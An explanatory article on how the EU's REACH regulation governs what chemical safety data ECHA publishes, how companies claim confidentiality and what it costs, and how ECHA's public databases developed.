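# Publication and confidentiality of chemical safety data under the EU's REACH regulation

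## What do companies submit under REACH, and who can see it?

REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) is the European Union's main law on chemical safety. Its formal text is *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). Any company that manufactures or imports a tonne or more of a chemical substance a year in the EU must send a file of safety data to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). ECHA publishes much of the file on a free public website, though the company can ask it to withhold certain items.

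REACH was a response to a shortage of information about chemicals already in use. Under earlier EU rules, a company had to test a new substance and notify the authorities before selling it from September 1981 onwards. Substances already on the market could stay there, often with little or no testing, and public authorities had to work out which of them were dangerous. These older substances made up nearly the whole market. *10 years in* (2017), a report by ClientEarth, an environmental law group that has taken ECHA to court over access to data, puts the number of chemicals in everyday manufacture or use at about a hundred thousand. According to the report, authorities lacked the information to decide which of them to regulate, and even the firms that used them tended to ignore the risks to their own workers.

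REACH shifted responsibility for chemical safety data to manufacturers and importers, who must find the data and run new tests if necessary. Under Article 5, headed "No data, no market", a company may not make a substance in the EU or sell it there without registering it. Old substances had staggered registration deadlines, and the last, for quantities above one tonne, was 31 May 2018, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law.

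The one-tonne threshold applies to each company separately. If forty importers each bring in 900 kilograms of the same substance, the total is 36 tonnes, but none of them has to register. Polymers are also exempt, though companies must register the building blocks they are made from. Substances that a firm makes only for product development are exempt for five years, or longer if ECHA agrees.

### What goes into a dossier

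To register a substance, a company (the registrant) submits a dossier with the contents set out in Article 10. The dossier identifies the company and the substance, including the substance's structure, purity and impurities. It gives the quantity, the method of manufacture and the uses, including those that customers have reported to the registrant. It also contains the hazard classification, the label and guidance on safe use. A registrant that wants an item kept off the internet includes that request in the dossier, with reasons why publication could harm its commercial interests or someone else's.

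The registrant must also submit hazard data, and the requirements increase with the quantity. From one tonne a year, a basic set of tests is required, although for many older substances below 10 tonnes, data on physical and chemical properties are enough. From 10 tonnes, the requirements include short-term animal studies. From 100 tonnes, and again from 1,000, the registrant must also submit proposals for longer and more expensive tests, which ECHA examines before testing begins. The preamble to the law justifies these tiers by treating volume as an indication of potential exposure for people and the environment. The indication is rough, because more people may inhale a substance when five tonnes of it are used in a household spray than when 5,000 tonnes stay inside a closed reactor.

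Some entries do not come from tests of the substance itself. Article 13 requires registrants to avoid tests on vertebrate animals where possible and allows them to use cell cultures, computer models or data on a chemical with a similar structure. Readers therefore need to check how a toxicity value in a dossier was obtained, since the value alone does not show this.

From 10 tonnes upwards, the registrant must also write a chemical safety report, in which it assesses the substance's hazards to human health and the environment, physical hazards such as explosion, and whether the substance persists and builds up in living things. If the substance is hazardous on these counts, the registrant must also describe how people and the environment come into contact with it in each use, estimate the exposure, and state whether the risk is under control.

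### One rat study, three levels of detail

The publication rules depend on how much of a study a reader gets to see. Article 3 of REACH defines a full study report, a robust study summary and a less detailed study summary. The example below illustrates the differences using a standard study design and invented numbers.

Suppose a company makes 50 tonnes of a solvent a year and needs a 28-day toxicity study in rats. It hires a contract laboratory, which divides forty rats into four groups and gives them daily doses of 0, 15, 50 or 150 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The rats given 150 milligrams develop heavier livers and liver cell damage, but the pathologist finds nothing harmful in those given 50 milligrams.

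The laboratory writes all this up in a study report. The law defines this as a complete description of the work that produced the information, and a scientific journal article can also count as one. In the solvent case, the report would be hundreds of pages long and include the weight of every rat on every weighing day, every blood value, the pathologist's reading of every slide, the purity of the batch, and any departures from the protocol. The report goes to the company that paid for it.

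The registrant condenses the report into a robust study summary for the dossier, giving the strain of rat, doses, group sizes, test method, main findings and conclusion. By definition, this summary must have enough detail for readers to judge the study for themselves and seldom need the report. A plain study summary needs only enough detail for them to judge whether the study is relevant. The registrant or its consultant writes the robust study summary, so ECHA receives the company's own account of a report that ECHA normally does not have.

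The chain ends with a single result, that no adverse effect was observed at 50 milligrams per kilogram per day. The registrant uses numbers like this to work out a "derived no-effect level", the exposure people should not exceed.

Each shorter version leaves out details that a critic might want. A toxicologist who has only the single result can compare the solvent with other solvents but cannot tell whether the laboratory used forty rats or twelve. The summary gives the number of rats, but it may not mention that two rats in the 50-milligram group also had enlarged livers and that the pathologist attributed this to chance. The toxicologist needs the full report to learn that.

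Study reports generally stay with their owners. Article 10 requires the registrant to possess the report legitimately, or to have permission to refer to it, but does not require a copy in the dossier. Article 36 requires companies to keep the information they need for their duties under REACH for at least ten years after they last made, imported, supplied or used the substance. They must hand it over if ECHA or a national authority asks. The wording is broad enough to cover study reports, but an authority will usually ask for one only after something in the summary looks wrong.

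### Authorities, competitors and the public

Three audiences have an interest in this material, and they see different amounts of it.

| | Authorities | Other registrants | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study report | On request | Need permission to refer to it, usually for a share of the cost | Not on ECHA's website |
| Robust study summary | In the dossier | Shared through the joint submission | Public unless ECHA accepts a confidentiality claim |
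| Single result | In the dossier | Shared through the joint submission | Always public |

ECHA, the European Commission and the national authorities that enforce chemicals law can see the dossier and the chemical safety report, whether or not the registrant has claimed confidentiality. Under Article 120, ECHA may also share information with a government outside the EU if a chemicals cooperation agreement exists and that government protects confidential information.

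Companies that register the same substance are usually competitors, but REACH requires them to make a joint submission. A lead registrant files one set of study summaries and the classification for all of them, which saves money and reduces animal testing. Each company files its own identity, production and use data separately, so competitors need not reveal their production volumes or methods to one another. A registrant can also file its studies separately, with an explanation to ECHA, if sharing would cost too much, if it would disclose commercially sensitive information and cause substantial harm, or if the registrant disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of data.

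Among competitors, a study report matters mainly because of who owns it. A newcomer who wants to register the solvent may rely on the existing summaries only if the earlier registrants give permission to refer to the full reports, and they will normally want payment. There are exceptions, for instance for summaries submitted at least twelve years earlier, or when cost-sharing talks fail and ECHA steps in. But in general a company cannot copy a robust study summary from ECHA's website and use it to get its own product onto the EU market. This reduces the concern that publication gives away expensive research, at least inside the EU, though regulators elsewhere may not ask who owns the data.

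Professional customers get their information from the safety data sheet that a supplier provides with a hazardous product. Everyone else depends on what ECHA publishes or releases.

### Publication, access on request, and the reasons for both

Article 119 lists two groups of information for online publication. ECHA always publishes the first group, which includes the classification and the result of each toxicity study. It publishes the second, which includes the study summaries and the total tonnage band (a range such as 100 to 1,000 tonnes), unless the registrant gives a commercial reason against publication and ECHA accepts it. The information appears in a database called ECHA CHEM. During 2025, ECHA added its inventory of classifications and information on regulatory action under several EU laws (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026), so visitors can now look up a substance's dossier and what regulators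 are doing about it in one place.

Article 118 covers information that ECHA holds but does not publish online. It applies the EU's general law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, under which anyone may request a document and the agency must either release it or justify a refusal. The article also lists four kinds of information whose release would normally harm commercial interests: the full composition of a mixture, the precise use of a substance, the precise tonnage, and the links between a manufacturer and its customers. ECHA may disclose even these in an emergency that threatens health or the environment. An applicant who is refused can complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court. The right of access covers only documents that ECHA holds, so it cannot be used to obtain a study report that a company has never given to the agency, however strong the public interest.

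The European Parliament and Council gave their reason for publishing in recital 117 of REACH. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in a law's preamble that explain the law but impose no duties. The Parliament and Council wrote that citizens should have access to information about chemicals to which they may be exposed, so that they can make informed decisions about using them. They proposed "free and easy access to basic data", including brief profiles of a substance's hazards. ECHA later used the name "brief profile" for part of its website. ClientEarth describes three layers on the site: an "infocard" for the casual visitor, a "brief profile" with more on hazards, and "source data" with the scientific entries from the dossiers.

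Recital 117's aim of informed choice is a good reason to publish the infocard but a rather weak one to publish the source data, because a consumer choosing a paint stripper has little use for a robust study summary. Recitals 19 and 27 help a little, since they give transparency, alongside enforcement, as a reason for making companies submit their data. ClientEarth goes much further and argues that outsiders should scrutinise what industry submits, feed their own knowledge into decisions, and steer customers and investors towards safer products. This is a campaign group's reading, but it fits the definition of a robust study summary, which makes sense only if someone will assess the study independently. Consumers can make an informed choice from results and labels, but scrutiny requires at least the summaries and sometimes the study reports.

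### What a registration number proves

ECHA checks little before a substance goes on sale, which strengthens the case for outside scrutiny. When a dossier arrives, the agency carries out a completeness check, normally within three weeks. Article 20 limits this check to whether the required elements are present and the company has paid its fee, and expressly excludes the quality and adequacy of the data. For some years an algorithm did most of the checking, and it could detect whether a field contained text but not whether the text meant anything. Staff now check certain parts of each dossier manually, but ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) explains that they verify only that the required data are present, not their quality.

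A dossier that passes the completeness check receives a registration number, and the company may then sell the substance. According to ECHA's *Dissemination and Confidentiality under the REACH Regulation* (2024), the agency's manual for registrants, the dossier enters the publication process as soon as the submission is complete. The public therefore often sees a study summary before any regulator has evaluated the science in it.

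ECHA makes that judgement later, if at all, in a compliance check, where its scientists examine whether the data meet the legal requirements. The law at first required ECHA to check at least 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band, and the Commission raised the minimum to 20% in 2020. Between 2009 and 2024 ECHA checked 15,500 registrations, or 23% of all the dossiers that companies had submitted, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025), a law firm's digest of the agency's annual figures. So for roughly three dossiers in four, the website shows the registrant's own data, which ECHA has not checked for compliance.

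Coverage is better for chemicals registered at 100 tonnes or more a year, at 34% according to the Bergeson & Campbell digest. In 2024 ECHA carried out 313 checks, which covered almost 2,000 registrations because one set of studies often supports many companies. It issued 208 decisions demanding more data. ECHA had picked dossiers that it suspected of having gaps, so the ratio of decisions to checks is not representative of dossiers in general. That year it also finished reviewing the responses to its earlier demands for 241 substances. Companies had supplied the requested data in about 70% of cases, and ECHA referred the other 30% to the member states, which are responsible for enforcement.

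## Which parts of a registration dossier are published?

Once a dossier has a registration number, ECHA's software determines, entry by entry, what the public may see. Most of the rules it applies come from two lists in Article 119 of REACH. The eight items in paragraph 1 are always public, and the seven in paragraph 2 are public unless ECHA accepts a confidentiality claim. A dossier also contains much information that is on neither list. According to its manual for registrants, ECHA treats some of this information as volunteered and publishes it unless the company has marked it confidential. ECHA never publishes the rest online.

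| Item in the dossier | Article 119 | Does ECHA publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| IUPAC name (the systematic chemical name) of a hazardous substance | (1)(a) | Always, apart from the exceptions in (2)(f) and (2)(g) |
| Name in EINECS, the EU's inventory of substances on the market by 1981 | (1)(b) | Always |
| Classification and labelling | (1)(c) | Always |
| Physical and chemical data, and behaviour in the environment | (1)(d) | Always |
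| Result of each study of toxicity to people or wildlife | (1)(e) | Always |
| Derived no-effect level for people, and the equivalent concentration for the environment | (1)(f) | Always |
| Guidance on safe use | (1)(g) | Always |
| Methods for detecting the substance in the environment and measuring human exposure, if ECHA has asked for them | (1)(h) | Always |
| Purity, and hazardous impurities or additives, if essential to the classification | (2)(a) | Unless it accepts a claim |
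| Total tonnage band | (2)(b) | Unless it accepts a claim |
| Study summaries and robust study summaries | (2)(c) | Unless it accepts a claim |
| Other safety data sheet information, such as the company's name, the registration number and the uses | (2)(d) | Unless it accepts a claim |
| Trade names | (2)(e) | Unless it accepts a claim |
| IUPAC name of a hazardous substance outside the transitional scheme for older chemicals | (2)(f) | Unless it accepts a claim, which lasts six years |
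| IUPAC name of a hazardous substance whose only uses are in research or as an intermediate (a substance that a factory turns into another one) | (2)(g) | Unless it accepts a claim |
| IUPAC name of a non-hazardous substance outside EINECS; safety data sheet information for a substance that needs no such sheet | Neither list | Unless the company marks it confidential |
| Chemical safety report, exact composition, exact tonnage, test laboratory, study sponsor | Neither list | Never |

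ECHA disregards confidentiality claims on items in paragraph 1, so a company cannot hide a bad test result by calling it commercially sensitive. The company can still claim confidentiality for the summary of the study behind that result, because study summaries are in paragraph 2 with trade names and tonnages, although outside scientists need the summaries far more than trade names.

### Chemical names

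The rule for names is the most complicated, because a systematic name reveals a substance's structure to competitors. If a substance is in EINECS, ECHA always publishes its EINECS name and reference numbers, since that inventory is already public. For a hazardous substance outside EINECS, ECHA publishes the IUPAC name unless one of the two exceptions in the table applies, in which case the company can ask ECHA to publish a vaguer name instead. If a substance outside EINECS is not hazardous, the company can choose whether its IUPAC name is published.

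When a claim to keep a substance's name confidential succeeds, ECHA also withholds the molecular formula, the structural diagram and the range of molecular weights, because a chemist could work out the name from them. It also withholds the identity of the material that the laboratory tested, and the titles and author names of any cited literature, because titles often name the substance. ECHA withholds the name and these linked details while it is still assessing the claim.

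A confidentiality claim covers one entry in one company's dossier. If five companies register a substance and four of them ask for its name to stay confidential, ECHA can publish it from the fifth dossier. ECHA therefore advises companies in a joint submission to agree beforehand on what they all want to keep confidential. It will also publish a name that is already public under another chemicals law it administers.

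### Volunteered items and items that stay offline

To keep volunteered items confidential, a company only has to flag them in the dossier, ideally with a sentence of explanation. There is no fee. Even so, ECHA's *Report from the advisory group on dissemination* (2013), written for the agency's management board, found no indication that registrants systematically claimed confidentiality for safety data sheet information on substances that did not need a sheet. The finding came within a year of ECHA starting to publish such information, so it is weak evidence of later behaviour, but it suggests that many companies will leave information public if that is the default.

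ECHA never publishes the chemical safety report online. Of the unpublished items, this is the biggest loss to outside readers, because the report contains the registrant's exposure estimates. ECHA does publish the fact that a company has carried out a safety assessment, unless it accepts a confidentiality claim for that information.

ECHA looked for a way to publish exposure scenarios, which describe the conditions under which a use is safe, such as ventilation or gloves. Suppliers attach them to safety data sheets. In 2013 they were the main safety data sheet information that ECHA held but did not yet publish. They were difficult to publish because ECHA received them only inside the chemical safety report, where each registrant arranged them differently, and because they could differ from the versions sent to customers. The dossier now has separate fields for uses and their exposure scenarios,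 and ECHA publishes some of the information in these fields unless it accepts a confidentiality claim.

The website therefore covers hazard much better than exposure. A reader can find the dose at which a solvent damages a rat's liver, but cannot check the registrant's calculation that a painter inhales less than a harmful amount.

The published information on the derived no-effect level has a similar gap. This level is the exposure that should be harmless to people, and a registrant calculates it by dividing a dose that is harmless to rats by safety margins called assessment factors. ECHA publishes the level, the method, the factors and the health effect the calculation is based on, but withholds the registrant's justification. For the solvent in the earlier example, a reader might see that the registrant divided 50 milligrams by 300, but not why it chose 300 rather than 600.

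ECHA also withholds the name of the laboratory, the study's sponsor and the report number. If a laboratory were found to have falsified its work, nobody outside the authorities and the companies could use the website to identify the other dossiers that relied on it. Some of this secrecy is sensible. ECHA protects the privacy of firms that supplied the animals and cages, for example, by keeping the field that names them offline. That reasoning applies less clearly to a commercial testing laboratory whose reports support the sale of a chemical.

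### How the filter works

ECHA uses software, rather than an official, to filter each dossier before publication. Companies prepare dossiers in a format called IUCLID, which has a separate field for each piece of information, and the software applies a rule to each field. It publishes the field, publishes a modified version or removes it, depending on any confidentiality flag, the company's entries in certain other fields, and conditions such as whether the substance is hazardous. It then turns what is left into web pages.

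The filter does not check the content of the text. ECHA publishes the whole safe-use section, so a company that enters its name there makes it public, even if ECHA has agreed to keep the name confidential elsewhere. ECHA also asks registrants not to write "see CSR" (chemical safety report) in this section, because the public cannot open that report and would be left without the information.

The registrant's choice of field can also determine how much the public learns about a study. In the rat study from the earlier example, two animals in the 50-milligram group had enlarged livers, which the pathologist attributed to chance. ECHA always publishes a remark about them if the registrant enters it in the field for remarks on results, but never if the registrant enters it under "overall remarks". A registrant may use the second field without intending to conceal the finding, and the authorities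 can read it in either place.

ECHA normally publishes the title and author of a journal article that a registrant cites, provided the substance's name is public. But if the registrant also fills in the field for the test laboratory, the sponsor or the report number, ECHA's filter treats the source as protected and removes the citation, even though the article itself is publicly available.

Companies can run a preview tool before submission to see what the filter is likely to remove. When a company updates its dossier, ECHA publishes the new version in place of the previous one and applies only the flags in the new version. A company that forgets to repeat a request may reveal information it had kept confidential for years. The request for the tonnage band is easy to miss because the company has to tick that box each time it creates a dossier.

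After filtering, the web pages still show whether the company filled in each possible entry and, if ECHA removed the contents, why. Someone looking for gaps in the safety data can therefore tell whether the company never submitted a missing cancer study summary or ECHA is withholding it.

### A result without its summary

Article 119 puts a study's result on its first list and the study's summary on its second, although the company enters both in the same record. When ECHA accepts a confidentiality claim on the summary, the filter therefore removes only part of the record.

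Suppose a solvent's manufacturer persuades ECHA to withhold the summary of its 28-day rat study. The public record would still show the type of effect studied, the test guideline, the year, the result of 50 milligrams per kilogram per day and any remarks on that result. It would omit the fuller account of the laboratory's methods. It would also omit the identity of the test material, which matters if the laboratory used a purer batch than the one on sale.

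If the registrant had taken the result from a study of a similar chemical, its argument that the two chemicals behave alike (known as "read-across") would also be missing. This argument may be the weakest part of the case, and a reader cannot judge the result without it.

Withholding a study summary matters most when the study is a company's own unpublished laboratory report. ECHA does not publish the title or author of such a report, so the summary is the only account of the method on its website. If ECHA withholds the summary, readers have to take the result on trust. For a journal article, the citation normally stays public even if ECHA withholds the summary, so readers can still find the article.

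For each type of hazard, registrants write an overview that draws on all the relevant studies. ECHA always publishes the overview's main values, its description of the key information and the justification for classifying or not classifying the substance. So a reader may find a company's explanation of why its solvent needs no warning label without the details of the supporting study.

### Adding up the tonnage

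Several companies may register the same substance, and ECHA has to combine their figures before it can publish a total tonnage band. It takes the latest version of each full registration and, for the last year reported, calculates:

tonnes manufactured + tonnes imported − tonnes directly exported − tonnes immediately used as an intermediate

ECHA adds up the tonnages that registrants report for a substance, leaving out any registrant that has asked to keep its tonnage confidential, and publishes the band into which the total falls. The top band in Article 119 is "over 1000 tonnes", but ECHA has added higher ones.

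In an example from ECHA's manual, the registrants of a substance together manufacture or import 57,782 tonnes, so the published band is 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. If one of them directly exports 50,000 tonnes, the total falls to 7,782 and the band becomes 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Subtracting exports is reasonable if the aim is to show how much of a substance stays in the EU for customers to use. It is less helpful to people who live near the factory, which may make just as much of the substance whether or not the company exports it.

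Confidential tonnages cause a bigger problem because ECHA leaves them out when it calculates the published tonnage band. If three registrants supply 900, 50 and 8,000 tonnes of a substance a year, and none of them exports it or uses it as an intermediate, the total is 8,950 tonnes and the correct band is 1,000 to 10,000. If the third company asks for confidentiality, ECHA adds up only the first two figures, gets 950 tonnes, and shows a band of 100 to 1,000 tonnes on its website.

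In the manual's examples, the label "Tonnage data confidential" appears only when all the companies with full registrations have asked for confidentiality. If only some have asked, the published band is a partial total but looks like any other. Anyone who ranks chemicals by volume should therefore treat the lower end of the band as a minimum and not rely on the upper end. The labels "Intermediate use only" and "Ceased manufacture" explain why there is no figure.

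### Substances notified before REACH

ECHA generally publishes less data on substances that companies notified as new under the earlier rules, Directive 67/548/EEC. REACH counts these notifications as registrations, so they appear on ECHA's website, but the filter applies more lenient rules to them.

ECHA explains that companies made the notifications in an older file format, which it has since converted, and that many of today's data fields did not exist then. Some information that is public under REACH was not public by default under the directive, and the notifiers keep that protection. Confidentiality claims that the authorities accepted under the directive remain valid without a new fee. ECHA still checks whether they are plausible, and if a name has since become public, it treats the claim as expired unless the company gives a full justification.

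The leniency ends if the company's quantity reaches the next tonnage threshold and it updates the notification accordingly, or if it proposes a new test on which ECHA must consult the public. In either case, the normal REACH rules apply to that registration from then on.

Companies had to test notified substances before selling them, yet the website may now show less about one from 1995 than about an older substance from 1965. A sparse page for a notified substance is therefore weak evidence that the company has little data.

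### How the website developed

At first, companies could review their own data before ECHA put it online, which delayed publication. ECHA's advisory group endorsed a plan to phase out this review, which the automated filter and preview tool have since replaced.

ECHA added considerably more data to the site in 2012. In February, ECHA (2012) opened a public Classification and Labelling Inventory with more than three million submission records on over 90,000 substances. It added the tonnage bands in July. In November, ECHA (2012) began to publish company names and registration numbers from dossiers. It had announced this change the year before, soon after two campaign groups sued it over the names of registrants. Until then, according to CHEManager's *Registrants of Hazardous Substances to be Named by ECHA* (2011), the public could link a company to a registered substance only if the company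 advertised the connection on its own website or in a suppliers' database.

By 2013 the published information had become hard to find. ECHA's advisory group supported a plan for a single entry point with simpler navigation. The group's report linked the project to data quality, since publication lets a wide audience scrutinise the data and contribute, but it also recorded a call to keep the site simple for the average citizen. ECHA adopted the three-layer presentation described earlier, from infocard to source data. It had aimed to open the platform in 2015, but the platform opened in 2016. The platform eventually held information on more than 360,000 chemicals, according to Textination's *ECHA*, a trade-press version of the agency's announcement. In 2022 ECHA said it would build a replacement.

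The replacement, ECHA CHEM, opened on 30 January 2024 with data from more than 100,000 registrations, according to National Law Review's *ECHA's New Database for Chemicals Includes Information from all REACH Registrations* (2024). However, AIHA (2024), an American association of occupational hygienists, reported that about 500 dossiers were still missing because of technical problems.

ECHA's old site combined the public information from all of a substance's dossiers on one main page, the "registered substance factsheet". The new database, ECHA CHEM, gives each dossier its own pages and links to them from a dashboard for the substance, so it should be easier to see where registrants disagree. In the first version, ECHA left out the person responsible for the safety data sheet so that readers could not use this detail to connect a dossier with a company.

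The changeover took almost two years, and some data became outdated in the meantime. ECHA froze the old factsheets on 19 May 2023, more than eight months before ECHA CHEM opened. At the launch, eChemPortal, an international search service run with the OECD, was still using the frozen pages. A refresh of the portal in 2026 revised about 5,000 registrations and added 1,229 substances, according to APA Engineering's *ECHA Enhances Global Chemical Data Access via eChemPortal Update*. ECHA has not checked most dossiers for compliance, so the firm, which sells compliance services, is too generous in describing the information as "verified".

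The Classification and Labelling Inventory moved to ECHA CHEM in May 2025. According to National Law Review, by then it contained seven million classifications from companies and more than 4,400 harmonised by the EU, covering about 350,000 substances. Information on regulatory action followed in September. The Austrian chamber of commerce told its members that ECHA switched off the old search page on 18 December 2025 (WKÖ, 2026). ECHA CHEM then became the only source of registration data on ECHA's own sites.

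An EU regulation in force since 1 January 2026 makes ECHA responsible for a common data platform that will link ECHA's data with those of the EU agencies for the environment, food safety, medicines and safety at work, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *Establishing a common data platform on chemicals in Europe* (2026).

Most recently, in July 2026, ECHA began publishing the names of companies that notify it of how they classify the hazardous substances they sell. A separate law on classification, labelling and packaging requires these notifications, even for quantities too small for REACH registration. Companies sometimes classify the same substance differently, and before July 2026 the public could not see which company had chosen which classification. Companies had until 30 June to request confidentiality and give their reasons. Authorities expect publication to help companies agree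 on a classification, according to Landbell Group's *Classification & Labelling and eChemPortal* (2026).

For a group notification, ECHA names only the company that filed it. For a classification that comes from a REACH dossier, it names the registrant, as CIRS Group's *ECHA to Disclose C&L Notifier Names on July 1!* explains. A company that gives a solvent a milder classification than its competitors do may now have to explain why to customers.

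### Downloading and reusing the data

Visitors can export search results and individual dossiers from ECHA CHEM. For researchers who want to compare thousands of substances, ECHA offers a separate bulk download, REACH Study Results. The download covered about 15,000 substances when it was first released, according to CosmeticOBS's *ECHA makes available REACH data on 15000 substances*, and about 23,000 after a later update described by APA Engineering.

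Anyone who downloads the data must accept ECHA's *Terms and Conditions of Use of the REACH Study Results*, which allow the data to be used only for research, education, writing safety data sheets, and classifying and labelling chemicals. Users may pass the data on if the recipient accepts the same terms. If a user breaks the terms and does not fix the breach within thirty days, ECHA can end the agreement, require the user to destroy every copy and ask for the removal of the data from any work based on them. ECHA updates the file only when it has the resources, so the file can lag behind the website.

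ECHA's *Rechtlicher Hinweis*, the German version of the legal notice for ECHA CHEM, allows people to copy and reuse information, even commercially, if they name ECHA as the source and do not distort the meaning. This permission excludes material in which someone else holds rights. To copy or reuse the whole database or a substantial part of it, users need written permission or a legal exception, such as the EU copyright exception for text and data mining by research organisations. ECHA also reserves the right to prohibit scraping (automated copying of web pages) and can block the IP addresses of people who break its rules.

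These conditions allow a wide range of scientific work. OpenChemFacts' *REACH (EU)* describes how the project downloaded the dossier sections containing aquatic toxicity results and used them as input to its own models. ECHA also supplies dossier data to the QSAR Toolbox, a program that predicts the properties of chemicals from their structure.

A campaign group could reasonably call its analysis research, but a company that wanted to sell investors a ranking of chemical manufacturers would struggle to fit its product under any of the four permitted purposes of the bulk download. The company could still look up the substances one at a time on the website, where access is free.

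## How does a company claim confidentiality, and how does ECHA decide?

A company that wants to keep an item off ECHA's website must flag it in the dossier and, for anything on the second list in Article 119, pay a fee and explain in writing how publication could harm its business. ECHA's manual for registrants includes a model claim by a fictional maker of thin-film coatings, Example Corporation. The firm attached many organic groups to a basic plastic building block until one combination gave its coatings the qualities that sell them. It wants to keep that substance's IUPAC name confidential because a competitor could use it to work out the structure and copy the coating. The law allows the claim because the substance is hazardous and falls outside the transitional scheme for older chemicals, but only for six years.

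### The flag and the fee

To claim that a substance's name is confidential, a company clicks the flag icon next to the name in IUCLID, selects "CBI" (confidential business information) and types its reasons into a box. If the box is empty, ECHA's submission system rejects the whole dossier. If the same information appears elsewhere in the dossier, the company has to flag it there too.

ECHA treats the submission as complete only when the company has paid the registration fee and any confidentiality fees. The 2024 manual lists confidentiality fees of €61 to €1,631 for a tonnage band and €183 to €4,892 for each study summary. The lowest fee in each range is for a micro-enterprise (broadly, a firm with fewer than ten staff) in a joint submission. The upper limits are out of date because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* raised the fees for large companies by 19.5% from 5 November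 2025, to match inflation in 2021 to 2023. It left the fees for small and medium-sized companies unchanged.

| Item | Large company registering alone | Large company in a joint submission | Micro-enterprise in a joint submission | What one fee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity, hazardous impurities and additives | €5,846 | €4,384 | €183 | All of them |
| Tonnage band | €1,949 | €1,461 | €61 | The band |
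| Study summary | €5,846 | €4,384 | €183 | One summary |
| Safety data sheet information | €3,897 | €2,923 | €122 | All such items |
| Trade names | €1,949 | €1,461 | €61 | All of them |
| IUPAC name | €1,949 | €1,461 | €61 | The name |

If Example Corporation is a large company registering alone, its claim costs €1,949. That is unlikely to deter it, since the registration itself costs €40,270 if the company makes more than 1,000 tonnes a year. ECHA charges separately for each study summary, so hiding forty of them would cost the same company €233,840. It could hide its name, its registration number and every use of the substance for €3,897 in total. The fees therefore discourage companies from claiming confidentiality for all their studies, where secrecy would harm outside readers most, but do little to discourage other claims.

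Companies have so far declared their own size when claiming a reduced fee, and ECHA has checked afterwards. A significant proportion declared the wrong size, according to ECHA's *Report on the Operation of REACH and CLP 2016*. From 5 February 2027, a company that wants the reduced fee must apply to ECHA for recognition as a small or medium-sized firm at least two months before it submits the dossier. Recognition lasts three years.

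A company can repeat an earlier confidentiality claim for free when it updates its dossier. It can also add a new claim in an update, for the same fee as in a first submission. But ECHA may already have published the item by then, and a claim for information that is already public fails.

### One page of reasons

ECHA bases its idea of confidential information on the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and on a World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property. A company claiming confidentiality must declare that, as far as it knows, nobody can obtain the information without its consent. It must show that it has a commercial interest worth protecting and describe what it does to keep the information secret. It must also explain how publication could harm that interest, showing a clear causal link between publication and the harm.

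The manual suggests two or three sentences on each point and no more than one A4 page in total. In the model claim, Example Corporation writes that its experiments took a lot of time and money and that the substance gives its coatings their main selling point. It argues that if ECHA published the name, competitors could reproduce the coating without testing all the alternatives. They could also infer which alternatives the company had tried and where its research was heading, and so bring out rival products sooner.

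It is not entirely clear how likely the harm must be. Article 119 requires a reason why publication is "potentially harmful" to commercial interests. The manual repeats that phrase, but its list of required elements includes an explanation of why release is "likely to cause harm", which is harder to show. Almost any disclosure to a competitor is potentially harmful, so some claims that meet the literal wording of the law would fail under a strict reading of the manual.

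ECHA searches for public copies of the information but otherwise judges the claim only on what the company has written, so the quality of the written justification matters a lot. It expects a company that relies on a contract to supply extracts or a detailed description. The manual mentions no inspection to confirm that a company restricts access to its secret.

### Turning an IUPAC name into a public name

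A company that claims confidentiality for an IUPAC name must supply a public name in its place, and ECHA rejects the claim if the public name is inadequate. The public name should disclose as much of the structure as possible without revealing the confidential details. Chemicals with similar structures often behave alike, so a scientist who reads the public name should still be able to form a view of the substance's properties. ECHA borrowed the method for creating these names from Canada's version of an American scheme.

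The company replaces part of the IUPAC name with a vaguer term. ECHA calls this masking. For one level of masking, the company only has to state what it has masked. A second or third level requires its own justification, and the maximum is three levels.

For the masking part of Example Corporation's claim, the manual uses this compound (the dots replace a long list of numbers):

3-ethoxy-…-dodecafluoro-2-(trifluoromethyl)hexane

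"Hexane" is a chain of six carbon atoms, and "dodecafluoro" means that twelve fluorine atoms are attached to it. The omitted numbers give the fluorines' positions: three on carbon 1, one each on carbons 2 and 3, two each on carbons 4 and 5, and three on carbon 6. The second carbon also has a trifluoromethyl group (a carbon with three more fluorines), and the third has an ethoxy group, which contains oxygen. The manual allows several public names for this compound, including the four below. The second and third names would show the omitted numbers in full.

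| What the company masks | Levels | Public name |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fluorine atoms | One | 3-ethoxy-polyfluoro-2-(polyfluoromethyl)hexane |
| The fact that they are fluorine | One | 3-ethoxy-…-dodecahalo-2-(trihalomethyl)hexane |
| Length of the carbon chain | One | 3-ethoxy-…-dodecafluoro-2-(trifluoromethyl)alkane |
| Length of the chain and positions on it | Two | Ethoxydodecafluoro(trifluoromethyl)alkane |

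Example Corporation's one-level version masks the number of fluorine atoms, but a reader can still see that the molecule contains a lot of fluorine and is probably a PFAS, one of a large family of very persistent chemicals. ECHA's committees worked on a broad EU restriction of PFAS during 2025, according to ECHA's annual report. If the company replaces "fluoro" with "halo", the atoms could be fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine, so the reader can no longer tell whether the substance is a PFAS. Both versions count as one level of masking, although the second hides much more of what a toxicologist would want to know.

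A chemist can work out the full name from the third version. Carbon number 6 has three fluorine atoms, which leaves it only one bond, to carbon number 5. It must be the end of the chain, so the chain has six carbons and the "alkane" is hexane. The two-level version prevents this by also removing the positions. A chemist can still count fourteen attached groups (twelve fluorines, one trifluoromethyl and one ethoxy). A chain of *n* carbons has 2*n* + 2 places for attachments, so the chain must have at least six carbons, but it could be longer. The chemist also doesn't know where the groups are attached.

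### ECHA's five steps

ECHA assesses claims on items from the second list in Article 119 in five steps:

1. ECHA checks that the claim meets the conditions for that kind of item. Example Corporation's claim would fail here if its substance were in EINECS and the company sold it for ordinary uses.
2. If the claim concerns an IUPAC name, ECHA checks the public name and the reasons for any extra masking.
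3. It searches public databases for the information.
4. It decides whether the company has shown a commercial interest, including what makes the information valuable and how the company protects it.
5. It decides whether the company has shown potential harm and a causal link between publication and that harm.

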